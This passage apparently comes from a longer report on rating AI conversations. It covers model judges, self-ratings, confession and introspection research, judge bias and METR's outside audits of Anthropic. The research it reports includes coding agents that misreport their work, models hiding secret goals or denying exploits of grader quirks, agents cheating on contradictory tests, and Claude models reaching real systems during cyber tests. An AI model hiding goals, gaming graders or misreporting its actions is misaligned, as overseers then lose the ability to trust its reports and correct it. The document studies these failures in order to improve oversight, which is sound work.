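All four models gave far higher scores than the experts did. The experts thought GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse with the one-line prompt, but three of the four models scored those sessions higher than its structured ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score could not correct such ratings, which resemble those of the selective chatbot in the invented example.

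The judges' reasons offer a partial explanation. They often praised a respectful tone, a coherent structure and quick progress towards a plan. In the same sessions, the experts complained about early advice and shallow responses to emotion. A polite counsellor that moves quickly to a plan will score well with a judge that rewards those qualities, whether or not the client was ready for a plan. Of the judges, Claude Opus 4.8 raised the experts' complaints most often, and its scores were the closest to theirs.

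The judges did better on narrower questions. All four rated the structured GPT-4-turbo sessions well above the one-line ones on partnership, as the experts did. Claude Opus 4.8's average partnership score across all 18 sessions was within 0.02 of the experts' average. It evidently detected the lack of collaboration but did not lower its overall quality ratings because of it. A company would do better to ask its judge several specific questions than to ask how well the conversation went.

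A judge's consistency did not show that it was accurate. When a judge scored the same session again, the reliability of its scores ranged from .33 to .96, depending on the judge and the scale. GPT-5.5 gave a 4 for empathy every time it scored a structured session, while the experts' averages were 3.12 and 3.20.

Two model judges may also disagree with each other. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decide whether each remark by a model counsellor was harmful. For five of the eight counsellors, the judges agreed on between 46% and 57% of remarks, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Agreement was higher for the counsellors GPT-3.5 (60%) and Gemini 2.5 (62%), which come from the same families as the judges, so neither judge seems to have favoured its own family. *MHSafeEval* attributes the disagreement to real differences between the counsellors. Those differences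 could explain why agreement varied from one counsellor to another, but not why the judges so often disagreed about the same remark.

A judge can also flag too many cases. *TherapyGym* compared a model judge with expert therapists and found an average recall of .90, meaning the judge caught nine in ten of the cases the experts had marked. The average F-score was only .55, so the judge must have raised many false alarms.

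### Clients who resist

The experts in the Japanese study found the simulated clients compliant and repetitive, and rated their naturalness at 4.65 out of 10. This probably contributed to the very poor agreement on softening sustain talk, since clients who hardly argue against changing give a counsellor little to soften. All four judges still gave high scores for this skill, even though the sessions barely tested it.

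In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients who push back. Each has a set of beliefs about herself and others, and becomes defensive when the counsellor's approach confirms her fears. They tested nineteen counsellor models with both these clients and more cooperative ones. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients and also judged the sessions.

General-purpose models got the best marks. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4's alliance score was 6.91, while no specialist counselling model from another research group exceeded 3.3. The four general-purpose models also scored higher for cognitive therapy skills with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. But counts of what these models did suggest that they avoided conflict by not addressing the resistance. They mostly offered general psychological information or asked clients to tell more of their story,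 and the clients cooperated in over 70% of turns.

Qin and colleagues conclude that model judges reward fluent avoidance. For example, when a customer disputes a correct charge, a support chatbot could score highly by pleasantly explaining how deposits usually work and asking about her plan, without ever telling her that the charge stands.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper claims. Four licensed therapists also rated some of the sessions, and the paper presents their ratings as directly contradicting the judge's. But the therapists rated only two specialist models and four versions of the researchers' own system, not the general-purpose models that the judge is supposed to have overrated. Of those six, the therapists' favourite also got the judge's highest score on four of its five measures of counselling quality.

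The strategy counts can also be read another way. A counsellor may ask questions and give information to avoid a difficult subject, but doing so can also be a sensible way to keep a defensive client talking. Motivational interviewing discourages counsellors from arguing with resistance. Therapists would have to read the GPT-5.4 sessions to tell whether the judge was rewarding avoidance or sensible technique.

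### Model counsellors that rate themselves

None of the judges in the Japanese study had been a counsellor in it, so it has no self-ratings, but it does allow a rough check of whether AI judges favour models from their own developer. With the structured prompt, the experts rated Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-turbo almost equally. Claude Fable 5 rated Claude's sessions 0.56 points higher than GPT-4-turbo's on overall quality, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them 0.39 higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rated Claude's sessions higher, by 0.55 points, so the Claude judges' ratings don't look like favouritism.

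*StoryMI* (2026), a system for generating counselling dialogues, comes closer to a self-rating. GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5, a model from another developer, both scored dialogues that GPT-5-Nano had generated. GPT-5-Nano gave lower scores than GLM-5 on five of six qualities, but scored depth 0.19 points higher.

*StoryMI* takes this as evidence that the model did not inflate its scores. But the two judges might differ in strictness, as clients and therapists do, and GPT-5-Nano could be harsh on everyone but a little less harsh on itself. Its strictness also did not make it more accurate. GLM-5's scores were closer to human ratings on four of the six qualities, and GPT-5-Nano's scores for naturalness were almost uncorrelated with the human ratings (.01).

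Two of the other studies incidentally include self-ratings. In Ψ-Arena, GPT-4o was one of the eight counsellors and also rated sessions in the role of the counsellor looking back. It gave its own sessions 3.78 out of 5, the same as Llama 3.3's and below DeepSeek's (4.03) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (4.08). In the study with resistant clients, DeepSeek-v3.2 was the judge and also rated GPT-5.4 above itself. Neither result rules out self-preference, because a judge can favour itself and still rate a much better competitor higher.

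Ansari and colleagues' study of medical consultations is better evidence. All 32 estimates, one for each model at each conversation length, were in the direction of self-preference. But the judges in that study read anonymous transcripts, and GPT-4o also received its session as a transcript in its Ψ-Arena prompt.

No published study appears to have had a model counsellor rate its own session both in the original conversation and in a new one. Khullar and colleagues' results, which come mostly from code and single actions, suggest that the rating given in the original conversation would be higher. Counselling would allow a fuller test than code or customer support, because real clients could fill in the alliance questionnaire after talking to the model and a panel of trained observers could rate the transcripts. Researchers could then see how far the model's two ratings differ, and which is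 closer to the client's view and which to the panel's.

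## What the participant can report that an observer cannot see

Even well-trained observers can judge only what they are shown. Suppose the phone company's chatbot tried to look up the second charge, got an error message, and guessed that the charge was a refundable deposit. The customer and anyone who reads the transcript would see only a confident explanation. The chatbot still has the error message in its context, so it could report that it guessed.

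That is the strongest reason to ask the participant, even one that tends to inflate its own ratings. But a score of 8 out of 10 would leave out the failed lookup, so the company would learn more by asking the chatbot what happened out of the customer's sight.

### What a transcript leaves out

| Missing from the transcript | Phone-bill example | Could an observer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The account lookup returned an error | Yes, from the company's logs |
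| Earlier sessions | A colleague promised the customer a refund last week | Yes, if the company stores them |
| Unshown reasoning | The chatbot wrote "probably a deposit" to itself before it replied | Yes, if the company keeps the reasoning |
| Options considered and dropped | The chatbot considered passing the case to a person | Only if it wrote the option down |
| Internal state | How strongly the model favoured "deposit" over "billing error" | Not from any text |

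Only the chatbot has access to its internal state and the options it considered but didn't write down. The company can give an observer everything else. If the company's software drops old reasoning from the context, the observer may have more information than the chatbot.

A model's report can be a poor substitute for these records. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes a test in which a planted file took the place of a legitimate software module. Coding agents ran the planted code in 62 trials. They expressed awareness of the risk somewhere in the full record of 46 trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although an audit confirmed 19 executions.

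Written reasoning also helps an observer tell a lie from a mistake. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" after one test failed. The log is enough to prove the report false, but nobody can tell whether it was dishonest without the agent's written reasoning. If the agent had just written to itself that one test failed, the report was dishonest.

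Reasoning is also an incomplete record. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that when hints influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned them only 25% of the time.

### Training a model to confess

Ordinary training can discourage admissions. If a grader rewards the chatbot for a convincing explanation, adding "I guessed" may lower the reward. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in 2025 with a method they called confessions. The model first answers the request, then writes a separate report on whether it complied with its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so an admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer. The phone company's chatbot could lose marks for its explanation and still get full marks for confessing that the lookup had failed. According to Dietz and colleagues, the method missed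 few cases of misbehaviour.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler version without a separate reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each paired once with a correct answer and once with a false one. After each answer the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, which was far more expensive. It was instructed to keep this goal confidential. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret goal. The trained version almost always did (an F-score of 0.98), and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

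The training did not stop the model from pursuing its secret goals. It also made the model follow the standing instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some of the confessions may therefore reflect disobedience to the order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

The secret goals were in the model's written instructions, so an observer with the full record could have read them. The experiment tested whether a model would disclose what it had been told, and the model admitted to secret goals whether or not it had achieved them. When the researchers showed the trained model tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had completed, rather than its own, it detected secret goals only slightly less well, though it recovered fewer details.

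### What models know about themselves

A person usually knows that she is hungry without watching herself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that other people don't have. To test whether a model has privileged access, researchers compare its reports about itself with a second model's reports about it, where the second model has the same outside information.

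Some apparent successes at self-report don't require information that only the participant has. After writing a sentence, a model can identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked other models to infer the setting from the same sentence. The first model's success depended on clues in the text that any reader could use.

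Models also predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared predictions by models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with results on nine sets of tests, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated only .24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour at least as well (.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (.35). Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

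Observers seem better placed to judge a model's usual conduct. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model observers largely agreed about which models were cautious (a correlation of .63). The models' own descriptions of their caution correlated −.14 with the human ratings.

Other experiments do find an advantage for the model itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on two small models and found no difference. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. A model may therefore have more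 to add about why it gave a particular answer than about how it generally behaves.

The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern that a word such as "poetry" produces inside Claude, then added that pattern while asking Claude whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

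Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to rating a conversation. He put the out-of-place word "bread" in Claude's reply and asked about it in the next turn. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activity before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. It apparently checked its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant what it wrote, which an observer with a transcript can't do. But the report can be wrong, since Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

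It is less clear what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which a written instruction made a model obsessed with a concept, without any change to its internal activity by the researchers. Open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injection in these trials too. They couldn't reliably distinguish the instruction from a real injection, so they may notice only that something is unusual.

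The most useful private knowledge for a rating would be whether the answer is right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity as they read a question, to predict whether they would answer it correctly. On factual questions that one model got right and another got wrong, predictions about a model were about 5% better when they used its own activity rather than the other model's. In maths there was no advantage. These classifiers read the activity directly, so a model asked in words might not be able to report even that much.

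### A reviewer inside the model

Dietz and colleagues report the most impressive case for asking the model itself. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit invented quirks in its grading, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of weights to this model that switch on only after it has answered. With these weights on, the model reviews its answer honestly.

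The added reviewer caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk. The model caught none without the reviewer, and an ordinary Llama 3.3 caught 46.1%. The reviewer often named the quirk, which an outsider could not have known.

This doesn't show that the model learned anything private by taking part. The researchers trained the added reviewer to review but didn't give the ordinary Llama that training. The reviewer also shares the weights that hold the quirks, so a fresh copy might recognise them just as well in a quoted transcript. In versions where the reviewer worked from the exact internal states behind the answer, overall accuracy was lower (85% to 87%, against 96%). A company could also give an outside judge a list of the quirks once someone had discovered them.

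### Faults the model doesn't recognise

If the chatbot believes that the second charge was a deposit, it will honestly deny any fault. Confession training can't fix this. Li and colleagues tried their method with hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to label its answers according to the facts, but much of it returned when the labels followed the model's own mistaken beliefs. The method apparently teaches a model to report what it believes.

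A model may also be unable to report its own goals. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

This objection is serious, but it applies more to verdicts than to facts. A chatbot that is wrong about the deposit can still correctly say whether it saw the account record. Coding agents often fail to separate the two. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent used a stand-in for the real program to test whether a plugin would start. It then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. An accurate report would have described only the test.

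*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) recommends linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it. A judge needs these links because honest and false reports can read alike. *RAILS* (2026) describes 30 pairs of cases with the same task and wording, but sound work in one case and defective work in the other. When given only the agent's report, none of the nine judge models approved the sound work more often than the defective work.

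### Why admissions outweigh denials

An admission is strong evidence if the model rarely admits to faults it didn't commit. A denial is strong evidence only if the model rarely misses or hides a fault. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an admission:

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × (share of faults admitted / share of sound answers wrongly called faulty)

For a denial, the fraction uses the shares that the model did not call faulty. The table applies the rule to the reviewers in *Split Personality Training*, assuming that 10% of answers are faulty.

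| Reviewer | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Chance of a fault after a flag | Chance of a fault after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, untrained | 0% | 0% | never flags | 10% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 1.7% | 75% | 5.7% |
| The model with the added reviewer | 96.6% | 4.7% | 70% | 0.4% |

The untrained model's denials are uninformative because it denies everything. The ordinary Llama is an outside judge, but we can expect similar figures from any reviewer that misses half the faults. Its flag raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 75%, while its silence lowers the chance only to 5.7%. The last row shows that training can make silence informative too, if the reviewer actually catches nearly every fault.

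Most models fall well short of that. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported following the rules after 12 of 20 violations, although some other models never did this. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. Supervisors most needed disclosure from the agents that cheated, but those agents mentioned the contradiction in about 51% of their reports, compared with about 83% for agents that didn't cheat.

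A model may also deny something by habit. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

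How often a model admits its failures can also change without warning. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. A company that measures how often its chatbot admits faults would therefore have to measure again after every update, even if the chatbot performs as well as before.

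A model's admissions can be unreliable. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Qwen3 models that often give false answers about politically sensitive events in China. When the answers appeared to come from someone else, the models judged them almost as well as an uncensored model did. They did worse when asked to confess to errors in their own last answer, and one model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Models can also invent confessions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted secret goal produced a detailed, sinister-sounding confession when asked directly.

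An apology is weaker still. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models that apologised to a user who disagreed still maintained their original claim 58.7% of the time. They also apologised more often when users pushed harder, in 42.4% of replies to strong challenges compared with 22.5% of replies to mild ones. Likewise, ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks an alarmed account of its own failings only after he had confronted it, and it made up part of that account.

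A judge should give most weight to admissions it can check. If a chatbot reports that an account lookup failed and it guessed, the judge can look for the error in the logs, but it can't do the same if the chatbot writes only that it could have been clearer.

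## When to use self-rating, a second model or an independent auditor

A supervisor can learn little from a chatbot's denial of fault, so someone other than the chatbot has to look for the failures it misses or hides. The table lists the possible raters by their distance from the conversation.

| Rater | Bias it removes | Bias or error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the same session | None | Leniency towards its own turns, deference to the customer, mistaken beliefs | One more message |
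| The same model in a new session | Most of the leniency and some of the deference | Taste for its own style, mistaken beliefs | Processing the transcript again |
| Another model of the same family | Quirks of one model | Preference for the family's style, errors from shared training | The same, plus a second model to test |
| A model from another developer | Most of the family preference | Errors that most models make | Another supplier, who receives customer data |
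| A panel of models from several developers | Quirks of one developer | Errors that most models make | Several times the cost of one judge |
| A human expert | Errors peculiar to AI models | Personal opinion, loyalty to the employer | Minutes of skilled time per conversation |
| An outside organisation | The company's interest in a good result | Dependence on the company for access | Weeks of work, and disclosure of confidential records |

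A more independent rater isn't always more accurate. A small model from another developer isn't biased toward the chatbot's replies, but it may misinterpret the billing rules, and a single human expert's score can reflect little more than opinion. Outside raters also can't see details such as the failed account lookup unless the company shares its logs.

Judging the conversation in a new session is the cheapest step and probably the most valuable, since it restored the accuracy that judges had lost in Khullar and colleagues' bug-fixing task. The company can still ask the chatbot in the original session what it did, and have the new-session judge check that account.

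### Judges that favour their relatives

A company whose chatbot runs on a Claude model might ask another Claude model to rate it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested whether such a judge is neutral. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered questions and summarised articles, 596 tasks in all, and then rated one another's work. Three trained people also rated every answer, and the researchers took their average score as the measure of quality. In simplified form, they fitted this equation to the models' ratings:

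judge's rating = judge's usual level + sensitivity × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

The own-answer bonus applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bonus only when a related model did. In one of the paper's illustrations, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and an own-answer bonus of 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, this judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

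The Claude and GPT judges scored other models from their own families higher than the human ratings justified. Even the older Claude models did this, though they showed almost no preference for their own answers. The Llama and Mistral judges didn't favour other models from their own families, and the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between good models. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bonuses. Using a judge from either family could therefore change which of the two ranked first.

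People's scores are an imperfect measure of quality, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tried replacing them with the average rating from models outside the family in question. The results were similar. However, the method assumes that people and judges have the same tastes apart from any favouritism, so it can mistake a judge's taste for numbered lists for favouritism, as can Yang and colleagues' test. A company choosing a judge would get a skewed rating whether the cause was favouritism or a taste for lists.

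All nine models date from 2023 or 2024. Newer ones may behave differently, as the Claude judges in Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling study seemed to, so a company should test its own judge for family preference. The test takes a few hundred human ratings of answers from at least two model families.

### Mistakes that judges share

A judge from another developer may still accept the same claims as the chatbot. If both treat the second charge as a refundable deposit, even an unbiased judge will approve the chatbot's explanation.

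To measure how far two models make the same mistakes, we have to allow for chance, because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. For verdicts that are simply right or wrong, a standard formula is

error similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each assess 80% of conversations correctly and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their error similarity is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. In that case both are wrong on 15% of conversations, so the second judge repeats three quarters of the first one's errors, compared with a fifth if their errors were unrelated.

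*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this formula to account for models' confidence and which wrong answer they choose. Nine models then marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but the link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between .35 and .65.

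For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Using a judge from another developer may also help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is unclear. The models all date from before 2025 and the tests were multiple-choice, so the study doesn't show how similar today's judges would be on support conversations. But a company shouldn't assume that judges from different developers will give independent opinions.

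Shared mistakes do the most damage in panels of judges. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of failures, and a supervisor reads every conversation that at least one of them flags. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 2.7% of failures (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, the panel misses about 15.5%, and adding more judges with the same blind spot can't bring that below 15%.

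It therefore makes sense to choose judges by which errors they make rather than by who developed them. A company can test several candidates on conversations in which staff have already found failures, and pick two that rarely miss the same ones. It can also give the judge evidence beyond the transcript, such as the customer's account record. That record would show that the second charge was not a deposit, even if the judge would have concluded otherwise from the transcript alone.

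### When an outside check pays

More checking catches more failures, but at some point the extra failures are not worth the expense. An outside check pays for itself when

failure rate × extra share caught × harm of a miss > cost of the check + cost of added false alarms

In an invented example, 1% of the phone company's conversations contain a serious failure, such as telling a customer to ignore a bill that she owes. The chatbot's own ratings catch 60% of these failures, and the same model in a new session catches 85%. Each missed failure does $500 of harm to the customer and the company together. The benefit per conversation is

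0.01 × (0.85 − 0.60) × $500 = $1.25

If false alarms stay the same, the check is worth doing when it costs less than $1.25. Having a model reread forty messages might cost 5 cents, so the company should do it for every conversation. A supervisor who needs 15 minutes at $60 an hour costs $15, which is twelve times the benefit.

The case for a supervisor is even weaker once the new-session check is running, because the supervisor then adds only the failures that the check misses. If adding a supervisor raises detection from 85% to 95%, the benefit per conversation is 0.01 × 0.10 × $500, or 50 cents. But some conversations have far more at stake. If a customer's medical alarm depends on her phone line, and wrong advice about it does $20,000 of harm on average, the same ten-point gain is worth $20 per conversation, and a supervisor should read every such conversation.

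False alarms can cancel the savings from catching extra failures. Each one costs the company another $15 of supervisor time. If the new-session judge flags two more sound conversations per hundred than the chatbot's self-rating did, this adds about 30 cents per conversation, and the check still saves money. At a little over eight more per hundred, it no longer does.

The formula should count only the harm that catching an error would prevent. A warning before the bill is due can save the customer the whole late fee, but a warning a month later saves her little. Timing is therefore another advantage of automatic checks over a supervisor who reads last month's transcripts.

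### Why people should still read a sample

Under this rule, paying a supervisor to read ordinary conversations at random wastes money, since nearly all of them are fine. But the company needs people to estimate the failure rate and the detection rates before it can apply the rule.

Estimating how many failures a judge misses can take a lot of reading. Suppose the new-session judge checks 100,000 conversations and flags 4,810, and staff confirm that 850 of these are failures. An expert then reads 500 of the unflagged conversations, for $7,500, and finds no failures. At 95% confidence, the failure rate among the unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 570 missed failures. The judge could therefore be catching only about 60% of failures rather than 85%.

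The expert will find missed failures faster among conversations where two judges disagree or where the customer complained again within a week. Some of the sample should still be random, because the judges won't disagree about a failure they both overlook.

A sample is more efficient for correcting an average score. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend combining a small number of human ratings with a large number of model ratings. In the simplest version, the judge scores all 10,000 conversations from a month and experts score 200 of them. If the judge's average across all 10,000 is 4.4, and the experts score the 200 lower than the judge did by 0.6 on average, the corrected average is 3.8.

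The researchers advise calculating separate corrections for each quality, such as accuracy or conciseness, and for chatbots related and unrelated to the judge. When there are no human ratings, they suggest a panel of judges from several model families, although Goel and colleagues' results indicate that a panel helps only to a limited extent. Neither method corrects the score of an individual conversation.

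### Four uses of a rating

Self-rating is enough when someone who has talked through a quarrel with her sister asks the chatbot whether she described it fairly. Nobody else depends on the answer, and if it is too flattering, she may lose a little insight. Self-rating works especially well if she asks something she can check, such as where the chatbot changed its view after she objected. Pasting the conversation into a new session takes a minute and should remove some of the flattery.

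That changes if she is about to act on the answer by cutting off her sister or stopping a medication. Missing a problem would then do enough harm to justify asking both another model and a person who knows her. A chatbot outside the conversation helped Allan Brooks see his delusion.

For routine product quality, the calculations above favour having a model judge every conversation in a new session, with specific questions and access to the company's records, and having people review a sample. Choosing between two chatbots calls for more care because the decision affects every later conversation. Picking a chatbot that fails in 1.2% of conversations over one that fails in 1.0% adds 2,000 failures per million conversations, or $1 million at $500 each. A panel of judges and several hundred expert ratings would cost far less. The judges should come from neither chatbot's model family, since a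 slight bias towards their own family can reverse a close result.

The decision rule is least reliable when a developer uses ratings as training rewards, because training changes the failure rate. If the failure rate is 1% and a judge catches 85% of failures, it detects failures in 0.85% of cases and misses them in 0.15%. Training against this judge could eliminate the failures it detects while doubling those it misses, if some of the missed failures earn high scores. The true failure rate would then be 0.30%, and the judge would detect none of those failures.

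A self-rating from the same session is a particularly poor training reward, because it could teach a chatbot to produce whatever makes it rate itself leniently. A judge from another model family is safer, but the developer should still keep at least one other judge and a set of human ratings out of training to test the result.

Differences between models can also make the training more effective. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned from the answers of smaller, specially trained models. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They generally gained more on tasks where student and teacher had made different mistakes, but the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −.85 to −.35 after the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy. These tasks had right answers, so the result may not carry over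 to rewards for tone or helpfulness.

Safety reports are the clearest case for an independent auditor. The company has an interest in the conclusion, the readers are mostly outsiders, and a missed danger may harm people who never used the product. Self-review can still help. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that models act on harmful goals of their own. An objection from Claude would be worth investigating, but its approval, like a chatbot's denial of fault, is weak evidence.

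Nobody knows the failure rate or the harm in such cases, but we can use the rule in reverse to find how likely a danger must be for an audit to pay for itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. At an assumed $4,000 per person per week, that staff time would cost $110,000. If an audit raised the chance of detecting a danger by ten percentage points, and a missed danger did $1 billion of harm, the audit would pay for itself if the danger had more than a 0.11% chance of existing, or about one in 900.

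### What makes an auditor independent

An outside human auditor can still reach the company's preferred conclusion if the company selects the evidence. An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the sample, whether the auditor sees the raw record, and whether it can publish what it finds. Most of the recent experience with such audits comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. METR examines the safety of a company's systems as a whole, not single conversations, but an auditor of the phone company's chatbot would face the same problems.

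In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, so preparing for an outside reader exposed a gap in the company's sample before that reader found anything.

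Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so this is a good use of a model. But Claude was judging Claude, so the search gives less reassurance about failures that Claude doesn't recognise as failures.

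The raw record matters because a summary can be accurate and still leave out the doubts. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

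METR used the private report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that they had.

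METR's October review of the same report's section on misalignment had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to write up. They call their review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples missing from the report's public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

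Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact that review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. A veto can weaken a review even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews never appeared. This review shows that Anthropic was willing to allow some criticism to be published. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

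Since then, the companies have begun to let assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November 2026. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

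The first results from this access are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. That is a real loss because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

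Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of these employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

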